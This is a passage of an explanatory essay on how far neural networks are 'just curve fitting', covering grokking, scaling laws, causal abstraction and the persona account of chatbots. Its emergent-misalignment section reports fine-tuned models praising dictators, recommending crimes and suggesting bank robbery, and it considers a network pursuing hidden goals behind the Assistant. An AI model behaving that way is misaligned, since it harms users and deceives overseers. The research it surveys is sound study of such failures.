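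The wrong formulas are weaker evidence than they look. The search program returns a formula even if the network's predictions follow no simple law, so the network may not have been using cosines of masses. The simulation also ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse, and a network could have predicted the positions from geometry alone. Lemos and others had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had his laws of motion built in. Vafa's experiment therefore shows that almost perfect prediction is poor evidence that a network has found a physical law, but not that networks can't find one. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the case to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. Newton's theory barely improved the predictions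 when it replaced Ptolemy's, but its one law of gravity also covered falling apples and the tides.

### Why large networks don't just memorise

Statistics textbooks commonly warn against curves like the one that predicts 17. That curve has five adjustable numbers for five points, so it can fit any five points, including their errors. Many networks have more weights than training examples. Judging by parameter count, one would expect these networks to memorise their examples and do badly on everything else.

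In an experiment published in 2017, which both Hasson and Freeborn describe, Zhang and others shuffled the labels on a set of pictures so that they no longer matched, then trained a network on the result. It learned nearly all the wrong labels and was no use on new pictures. They then trained the same network on the same pictures with the right labels. It again learned nearly all of them, but it also did well on new pictures. The network was large enough to memorise all the labels in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

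Making a network larger can also improve it well past the size at which textbooks would predict harm. As researchers add parameters, the network's error on new data first falls and then rises, until the network is just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that point the error falls again, a pattern known as double descent. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a forum post whose title is a joke name for neural networks, offers the explanation that a larger network can represent more functions, and some of the additional ones that fit the examples are simpler. Freeborn adds that the usual training methods may favour simple functions.

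A commenter on the post objected that nobody has defined "simple" in a way that makes this explanation work. In the sparse parity problem, the answer depends on a few secret positions in a string of 0s and 1s. The answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s. For example, if the positions are the first, third and ninth, the answer for 101000001 is 1. A tiny circuit can compute this rule, but if the examples contain a little noise, researchers believe that finding the rule takes an exponential amount of computation, and networks do badly at it. Predicting a protein's shape looks far more complicated, since scientists searched for the regularities for decades with little success, yet networks have learned to do it. A useful definition of simplicity would have to count predicting protein shapes as simple and sparse parity as complicated, and the commenter didn't know of one.

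A network's preference for simple functions can take a long time to appear. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of these right but failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Training included a penalty on large weights, and earlier work had found that without it, such networks only memorise their training examples.

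*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a network's internal complexity usually falls when it groks, and argues that sceptics struggle to explain this. This fall is certainly a problem for anyone who expects a network to memorise because it has so many weights. It is less of a problem for the curve comparison, because statisticians often penalise large coefficients to keep a flexible curve from swinging about. The comparison can accommodate all these results if one adds an account of which curve training will produce out of the many that fit, but that account is mostly missing at present.

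### One function, many procedures

The line y = 1.5x + 0.3 determines the answer for each x, but not how to compute it. When x is 6, for example, there are at least two ways to get 9.3. One can multiply 6 by 1.5 and add 0.3, or start at 0.3 and add 1.5 six times. Both methods agree with the line, but the second takes longer as x grows and works only for whole numbers.

The same gap exists in a network, where it matters much more. GPT-4 has trouble counting lists of 29 letters, probably because of how often each number appears in its training text. That reason fits the curve comparison well but doesn't explain how the model counts.

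The flat pieces don't help much with finding a network's algorithms. For any one input to a ReLU network, a researcher can find its region and get an exact formula for the effect of small changes to the input. That formula holds only within the region, and a different one applies in the next. Millions of these formulas would be no easier to understand than the clerk's list of multiplications. Researchers have had to look inside networks in other ways to find algorithms.

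*A Surprising Development* uses the comparison to argue against the fear that training creates an agent inside the network that pursues some version of the loss as its goal. Least squares fits a line by minimising squared errors, but the resulting equation, such as y = 1.5x + 0.3, doesn't refer to those errors. The post adds that what a network learns depends on the data as well as the loss. This is a fair point about the loss, but it doesn't rule out agents in general. The post concedes that "function" is a broad enough term that a fitted function could implement one. The commenter made the related point that researchers have found structures such as grammatical parse trees inside language models, which any theory that considers only inputs and outputs leaves out.

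### Is it enough to understand the recipe?

Hasson and colleagues accept that a network is a fitted curve and think people can understand it as one. They use "direct fit" to mean adjusting millions of parameters to a large and varied body of data without anyone specifying the rules behind the data. They argue that networks look like black boxes only because people expect to find readable rules in the weights. They call networks "glass boxes" because people choose the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and can inspect every weight. They compare direct fit to evolution, which biologists explain with a few principles even though they can't predict what species will exist in a million years. They also stress the training data, which accounted for the difference in results in Zhang's experiment.

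*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) similarly suggests that how well people can understand a network depends on how far they can compress its description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels that they grasp how it works. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules that comes close for Go, and any short list leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game. Recognising objects also depends on many unrelated facts. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle.

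Lillicrap and Kording limit their claim to what people can understand so far. They allow that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They suggest a demanding test for such a language, which is that programmers should be able to use it to write a strong Go program without training a network.

The training recipe is worth understanding because it tells people how to build a network and how to change one by changing the data or the objective. It is much less useful for questions about a particular trained network. For example, the training code won't show whether a model has an exception to its refusals. The recipe, the data and the random starting weights together determine every final weight, so rerunning the training could in principle reproduce the model, but that would only produce another copy of the existing weights.

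Hasson and colleagues would reply that any rule researchers find inside a network is a property of the data, and that the network doesn't use it. A study that Freeborn describes is good evidence against this as a general claim. Li and others trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello and found a record of the board in its activations. When they altered the record, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

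### Does the network understand anything?

People also use "just curve fitting" to deny that networks understand their subject matter. This is a different question from whether people understand networks, but the two are connected, because what a network has learned affects how short an explanation of it can be. Researchers can look for a short rule if the network has learned one, but if it relies on thousands of unrelated tricks, a faithful explanation will have to list them.

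Freeborn counts the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the sceptics, and Pearl's work on causation suggests one reason for doubt. Pearl distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of y when one observes x, from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when one makes x happen. Rain is likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. A curve fitted to observations estimates the first probability and can be badly wrong about the second. How much this counts against a network depends on its training data, because a network trained on experimental results would be fitting the second probability.

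Freeborn thinks that curve fitting and understanding are compatible. He uses a deliberately undemanding definition, on which a system understands a property of something if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, and if it can use the model to make predictions. One of his networks learned a doughnut-shaped surface from the values of a formula at separate points in space. The learned surface has exactly one hole, although the training data contained no explicit information about holes.

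In another example, Freeborn trained a system on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, fitting the planet's position in the sky directly against time. The system reproduced the observations, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. He built a second system on the assumption that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, which left only a few numbers to fit, such as the ellipse's shape and the length of the Martian year. It found an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096 and a year of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. The second system did better because Freeborn had already chosen the kind of curve, just as someone has to choose a straight line before least squares can give 9.3.

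Freeborn concludes that networks often have real understanding, but that it tends to be fractured, a patchwork of local regularities instead of a few general principles. Flexible networks can represent a patchwork easily. Training improves them in small steps, so it will often reach a patchwork before a general rule, and once the patchwork predicts well enough, there is little pressure to change it. The modular-addition network got past this stage and learned a general rule because a simple one existed and the penalty on large weights kept pushing training towards it. Freeborn's conclusion fits Vafa's results well, but his own examples give it limited support because they are small and he leaves language models for later work. He also allows for exceptions, so no single network could refute his conclusion.

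Comparing a neural network to a best-fit curve can help explain why networks in general become unreliable far from the data they were fitted to. It can't explain how the network that memorised shuffled labels, the one that learned modular addition and the one that predicted orbits without Newton's law differ, because all three are functions fitted to data. Explaining what one of them has learned requires a description that isn't true of the others.

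## Which other comparisons and high-level models predict what AI systems do?

People have also tried richer comparisons than the best-fit curve. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI systems to the weather and to human minds, and others compare them to markets or to characters in a story. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse worked out a way to judge such comparisons.

### How an analogy can predict something

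The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hesse's method as drawing a table with a familiar system in one column and a less familiar one in the other. Some rows list known similarities, some list known differences, and the rest list properties of the familiar system that nobody has yet checked in the other. Only these unchecked rows, called the neutral analogy, can yield a prediction.

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted the laboratory fluid, but nobody knew whether they attracted lightning. Franklin guessed that they would and called for an experiment. He was right, and lightning rods now rely on this property.

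Two systems can be alike in many ways without sharing a further property, because some similarities are irrelevant to it. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines, but the fact that white swans gather in flocks is no reason to expect lines of equal length to come in groups. Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the familiar system, to the property one wants to infer. She also required that the two systems not differ in anything essential. According to the encyclopedia, the causal requirement is too strict, since Franklin's argument was persuasive without any known cause, but it is still worth asking why the known similarities would make the inferred one likely.

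### Weather, minds and markets

Hesse's table for the two comparisons that Hendrycks and Hiscott draw might look like this:

| | Weather and a neural network | A human mind and a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Huge numbers of parts affect one another in complicated ways | The same, and both produce language |
| Different | Forecasters have equations for the air; nobody has agreed on any for a network's "thoughts" | Researchers can record everything inside a network, but not inside a brain |
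| Not yet compared | Do a few large-scale quantities determine what happens next? | Do stable traits predict behaviour in new situations? |

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, a pressure, a humidity and a wind. A computer uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate these values a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the next day. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because the equations describe averages over vast numbers of them. Weather forecasting shows that a complicated system can have a good high-level theory, but it doesn't tell us whether neural networks have one or which quantities would replace temperature and pressure.

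Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI systems to minds to argue that nobody is likely to spell out an AI system's reasoning step by step. A driver often can't explain choosing one parking space over another, because too many unconscious factors went into the choice. This is good evidence that people can't report all their own reasons, but weaker evidence about what an outside researcher could find with a complete record of the driver's brain. Someone studying a network is closer to that researcher's position than to the driver's.

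Some evidence for high-level descriptions doesn't depend on analogy. Models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. But later layers may be compensating for the missing ones, which is called self-repair, and researchers would then have to study those later layers to understand what happened.

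Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter essay, compares networks to markets and biological evolution, which also produce order that nobody designed. The essay concludes that people may never be able to explain networks perfectly. It draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the outcome of some processes can't be found any faster than by going through every step. But a process whose details are unpredictable can still be predictable on average. Economists can't foresee each purchase, but they can usually predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises. The market comparison gives a reason to expect limits on explaining networks, but it doesn't show which questions about them can't be answered.

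The comparison with minds has one advantage over the others because language models learn from text that people wrote. This training is a causal reason to expect some human patterns to carry over, and the account of language models as characters depends on it.

### Treating a program as if it wanted something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, an approach he called the intentional stance. One works out what the system ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. This doesn't require comparing the system to another or looking inside it. Someone playing a strong chess program can predict that it will capture a queen she leaves undefended, and that it will win. She can't predict most of its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

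In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asked whether the beliefs and goals that people attribute in this way are real. He suggested that a pattern is real if there is a description of it shorter than a list of every detail, even if the description contains some errors. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular stripes with nine dots wrong, one can instead describe the stripes briefly and give the position of each wrong dot. Each position takes log₂(900), or about 9.8 bits, so all nine take about 88 bits, and the whole description is much shorter than the list. If half the dots were wrong at random, describing the stripes would save nothing. Dennett accepted that two people could reasonably prefer different descriptions of the same dots, one simpler and the other more accurate.

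By this standard, a high-level description of an AI system can be real even if it is imperfect. But the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior only if we know the system's goal and the system is good at pursuing it. A chess program's goal is clear, but people disagree about what goals a chatbot has, if any. The stance also does not predict mistakes like GPT-4's trouble counting lists of 29 letters, since a rational agent that can count to 30 can count to 29.

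### What next-word training predicts

Thomas McCoy and colleagues explained those counting errors as part of a more general theory. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they reasoned that a model trained to predict likely text should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common, even on tasks with a definite answer, where frequency shouldn't matter. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

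One task was to decode a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding procedure is the same in both cases. McCoy and colleagues had predicted the direction of this effect, but not its size, from the training objective alone.

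These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable string of text. Further training can evidently shrink the effect greatly, but how much remains in current models is unclear.

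### Laws about averages

The most successful high-level predictions in deep learning are about the average loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Formulas like this are called scaling laws. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so doubling the number of weights would cut the second term by about 21%, and doubling the text would cut the third by about 18%. Other researchers later disputed the exact estimates.

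The team's results implied that the largest models of the time had too many weights for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher and did better on most tests, as the team had predicted.

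A scaling law doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain, because the loss is an average over every token in the text. A model could lower the loss by getting slightly better at punctuation or much better at chess. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to its technical report (2023). But on one task, judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed that trend by getting nearly everything right.

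Simon and colleagues think that scaling laws are early pieces of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare such laws to Boyle's law for gases, which people found by measurement long before anyone could derive it. Another of their examples, the edge of stability, is simple enough to work through. Suppose a network has one weight θ and its loss is ½λθ², a bowl whose steepness depends on λ. The gradient is λθ, so a training step with step size η changes the weight to

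θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

If λ is larger than 2/η, the number in brackets is below −1, and the weight swings further from the bottom of the bowl at every step. But in experiments that compute the gradient from all the data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, with the loss still falling. With a step size of 0.01, for example, one can predict before training that the sharpest curvature will level off near 200.

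Learning mechanics also covers rules for choosing settings such as the step size on a small network and carrying them over to a large one, which saves expensive trial and error. Simon and colleagues want to state where the theory applies, and they expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks. They list predicting scaling laws from first principles as an open problem. Even if they succeed, a theory of averages would describe training in general and probably wouldn't predict whether a particular chatbot will lie to its users.

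### Language models as characters

The most ambitious high-level account of what a chatbot will do treats it as a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the version used at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and credit the idea to several earlier writers, from 2022 onwards. A network learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict text. To predict the next word of a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Later training picks out and refines one of the characters the network can simulate, the helpful Assistant. On this account, the network is like an author and the user is talking to one of its characters.

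The account comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. One asks what sort of character would give a certain answer, and expects training on that answer to make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form the rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious. A malicious programmer puts a security hole in the code half the time, and an honest one does so 1% of the time. The chance that the Assistant is malicious then rises to 34% after one insecure answer and 96% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, an honest programmer would be as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the answer would leave the chance at 1%. Marks and colleagues think this strict form of the account is probably too strong, but it illustrates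 what the account predicts.

#### Bad code and bad behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same sort of code as material for a security course.

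Both results fit the character account well, but it didn't predict them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. The idea of language models as characters was already three years old when the team made this discovery. Explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it, particularly with so many characters to choose from. If the insecure code had only made GPT-4o careless, one could have said that training had selected a careless character. The account needs support from consequences that nobody had checked when it was proposed.

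#### Looking for the character inside the network

One such consequence is that misaligned models should contain features that represent bad characters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that the training data didn't have to be code, since GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to consider robbing a bank.

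They searched for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million candidates by how much more active each became after the harmful training. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. For the most promising features, they also checked whether subtracting the feature from misaligned models' activations reduced misalignment.

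The feature with the strongest effect was labeled the "toxic persona", and it is also active when the network processes quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the misaligned models. It also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

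This is good evidence that something like a character is involved, but it is too simple to say that an evil character took over. Most of the ten strongest features concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction. Different kinds of bad data also led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and none of these matched the effects of any single feature. Wang and colleagues add that their case was easy because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

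If the characters come from the original training text, we should be able to find them there. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

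Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful training. A model with 14 billion weights processed the same responses twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from who was supposed to be speaking. The differences in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, overlapped about 657 times as much as random patterns would. Removing the shared pattern throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

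Nadaf also tested the character account against a rival by spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects, and the misalignment got stronger. The character account predicts this, because someone who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to be a bad person than someone who is only wrong about medicine. On the rival account, misalignment spreads because the weight changes that produce bad advice happen to affect other behaviour too, so spreading the data over more subjects should have weakened the effect.

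All these results come from one model, and there are two other reasons for caution. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked the learning itself rather than only its spread. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, the teaching version produced slightly more misaligned answers, the opposite of what the character account predicts.

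#### A rival explanation

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from data, and that talk of evil characters is a mistake. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the harmful training data. After training, prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before the harmful training, it was close to zero. The best-fit curve's predictions similarly depend on where the data lie.

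They also found that models simply told to act evil showed no such pattern, and that rewriting the data in another format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut misalignment by about half. We would expect neither result if training just switched the Assistant to an evil character.

The distance measure predicts which prompts will go wrong, which the character account doesn't. But the correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging usually makes a relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts. The distance measure also doesn't explain why bad advice leads to malice rather than just more bad advice. Both explanations could be partly right, with the data determining where a change of character shows up.

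Part of the difficulty is that emergent misalignment is unstable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that stopping training earlier usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that how quickly a misaligned model seemed to recover depended largely on the length of the responses in the new training data. The usual measure, the overall rate of misaligned answers, is also crude. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar rates can misbehave in markedly different ways. The rate alone would barely distinguish the models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which were trained on bad medical and sports advice and gave misaligned answers 26.8% and 27.3% of the time. An account of character ought to predict how models misbehave as well as how often.

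#### What the character leaves out

Marks and colleagues discuss several ways in which chatbots don't seem much like a human character. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one Claude model answered that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then immediately said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the author and not the character, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic might write a mathematician who gets sums wrong. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but it makes the account hard to refute, because nothing a chatbot does could count against it if human-like behaviour is evidence for the character and strange behaviour is put down to the author's clumsiness. Testing the account would require a way to tell in advance which mistakes come from the author and which from the character.

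They also report an experiment whose result is harder to explain in other ways. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether to ask for a task the model tends to prefer or for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its Assistant training, the same network gave each result about half the time across many versions of this test. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text even when the model was writing the user's words.

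Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, with no goals except those of the characters it runs. In between, it might have learned a simple habit of switching to whichever character keeps users talking, so the system as a whole would pursue a goal that none of its characters had. Only if the operating system view is right would fully understanding the Assistant be enough to predict what the system will do. They think the character might explain less of the behaviour as companies train the Assistant more heavily, though they didn't notice this happening in 2025.

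### From analogy to model

The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, judges an analogy by how similar two things are and a model by how well it accounts for the evidence. To be tested as a model, a high-level description has to name the quantities it uses and predict a result before anyone has observed it. It is also much more useful if people know where it fails. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which began as a comparison with the solar system, met all these conditions. It gave the right results for hydrogen and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, failed for atoms with more than one electron.

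Scaling laws come closest to this standard. They are stated in terms of the number of weights and the amount of text, they correctly predicted that Chinchilla would beat a much larger model, and researchers know not to rely on them for particular abilities. The comparison with weather doesn't yet include any quantities to measure. The character account is in between. Researchers can measure its features, and a few of its predictions have held up, but nobody can yet list the characters a network has learned, say how likely each one is, and calculate from that what a new round of training will do.

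## Can a high-level description of a system ever be exact?

Some high-level descriptions leave out nearly everything about a system but are exact about what they include. Scaling laws are only approximate, since they predict a model's average loss closely but not perfectly. Researchers have a precise test for whether a description is exact, called causal abstraction, which applies to neural networks as well as to simpler systems.

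### Intervening before or after simplifying

The test compares two models of the same system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats each model as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. In a detailed model of a neural network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the rules. The simpler model has fewer variables, such as the steps of an algorithm. Anyone who proposes a simpler model must also supply a map that translates states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one.

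To intervene on a model, one holds a variable at a chosen value, ignores the rule that normally sets it, and lets the later variables respond. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. In symbols,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the detailed model, H is the simpler one, and τ is the map between their states. Run gives the final values of all the model's variables. The intervention i changes something in L, and ω(i) is the corresponding change in H. The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in H. Matching the network's outputs in normal use isn't enough, because different procedures can give the same outputs.

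### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, then adds c, and that a certain group of activations represents S. To test this, a researcher can run the network on (4,5,6), copy the activations that supposedly represent S, and insert them while the network processes (1,2,3). If the hypothesis is correct, this changes S from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of its usual 6. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

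Other results would suggest different faults in the proposal. If the output were still 6, either S isn't in the swapped activations or the network keeps another copy elsewhere. An output of 15 would suggest that the activations carry all three numbers, and an output of 9 would suggest that they carry only one. A result like 13.7 might mean that the network doesn't keep the numbers separate at this point, or that the swap put it into a state that never occurs in normal use.

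An output of 12 doesn't prove that the network adds a and b first. Each number in (4,5,6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1,2,3), so replacing any two numbers raises the total by 6, and a network that first added b and c would also output 12. Copying the activations from (10,20,30) instead would distinguish the possibilities, because the output would be 33 if the copied activations stand for a + b, 42 for a + c and 51 for b + c.

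Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy. If 940 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, the accuracy is 94%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% as an exact abstraction and anything lower as an approximate one. However, a score of 100% covers only the swaps that researchers tried, and a low score may be no better than chance, which is about 50% on a task with yes-or-no answers.

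Adding exceptions to the simpler model can often make an approximate match exact, but with enough exceptions the model could become as complicated as the network. As with Dennett's striped picture, one has to choose between a simpler description and a more accurate one, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may explain more.

### An exact description of a small network

Geiger and colleagues also give an example of a network that has an exact high-level description. The network takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if the inputs within each pair (the first two and the last two) are equal in both pairs or different in both pairs. The high-level description has three steps: compare x₁ with x₂, compare x₃ with x₄, and check whether the two comparisons agree.

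The network's first layer has four ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is therefore 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the other pair. The remaining layers compute

output = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

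This is 0 when the answer is yes and 0.01 when it is no. (The weights as printed lack the minus sign before 0.99, but without it the network would be wrong whenever both pairs differ.)

Given (1,1,0,1), the network outputs 0.01, because only the first pair matches. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values for an input that begins with 1 and 0 changes d₁ to 1 and the output to 0. The simpler model predicts the same change. It discards whether h₁ or h₂ is active, and therefore which of the two inputs was larger, but nothing later in the network depends on this.

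Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and others trained a network on a version of the same task. They couldn't match the steps of the simpler model to separate groups of neurons, but after rotating the activations they could match them to separate groups of the new coordinates. With two neurons whose activations are p and q, rotating can mean replacing p and q with their sum and difference, suitably scaled. Rotating loses no information, and it can turn a quantity that was spread over both neurons into a single number.

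### Cellular automata

Exact high-level rules also exist outside AI. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for them in elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random.

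Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of N cells with a single larger cell and looked for a rule that the larger cells would follow. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, write the requirement as

P(f_A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = f_B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring blocks, and P maps a block to a single cell. The left side applies the detailed rule N times and then simplifies, while the right side simplifies first and then applies the coarse rule once. This is much the same test as for the adding network, except that it uses different starting patterns instead of interventions.

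For rule 146, each block of three cells becomes one larger cell, which is 1 only if all three are 1. The larger cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. If nine cells read 111 111 110, three steps of rule 146 leave the middle three as 110, which maps to 0. Mapping the blocks first gives 1, 1 and 0, and one step of rule 128 also turns the middle cell into 0. A computer can check all 2⁹ = 512 patterns of nine cells this way. If the two results match for every pattern, the coarse rule is exact for a row of any length and any number of steps.

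Rule 128 predicts how solid stretches of 1s shrink, but not the random-looking pattern around them. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a small change to the starting row under rule 146 produces differences that keep spreading, while the coarse picture stays exactly the same. A high-level description can therefore be exact even when the details it discards have large effects, as long as those effects never change the quantities it keeps.

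Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants made by swapping left and right or 0 and 1. They suspected that they couldn't coarse-grain these only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Song and Grochow later used larger blocks to find 56 more coarse-grainings between pairs of rules, but left open how to prove that all of them have been found.

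Exact high-level descriptions are often less useful than the figure of 240 suggests. Given the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut to predicting it in detail. It still has an exact coarse-graining to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0. The map sends the block 01010 to 1 and every other block to 0, so this description shows only that 01010 never appears after the starting row. Another coarse-graining of rule 110 discards almost nothing, reducing the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 states.

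Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, has a more useful exact high-level description. In the model, a 1 is a car and a 0 is empty road. The high-level description groups the cells into pairs and records only whether each pair is empty, half full or full. It predicts how traffic jams move, but not which cell of a half-full pair contains the car.

### Computer programs and gases

A programmer who writes "total = price × quantity" can predict the result exactly without thinking about transistors. Engineers make this possible by designing chips so that small differences in voltage don't affect the result. In one older family of chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and one above 2 volts counts as 1, and each component outputs a clean signal even if its input is slightly noisy. But the program doesn't show how much heat the chip gives off, or what will happen if stray radiation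 changes a stored digit.

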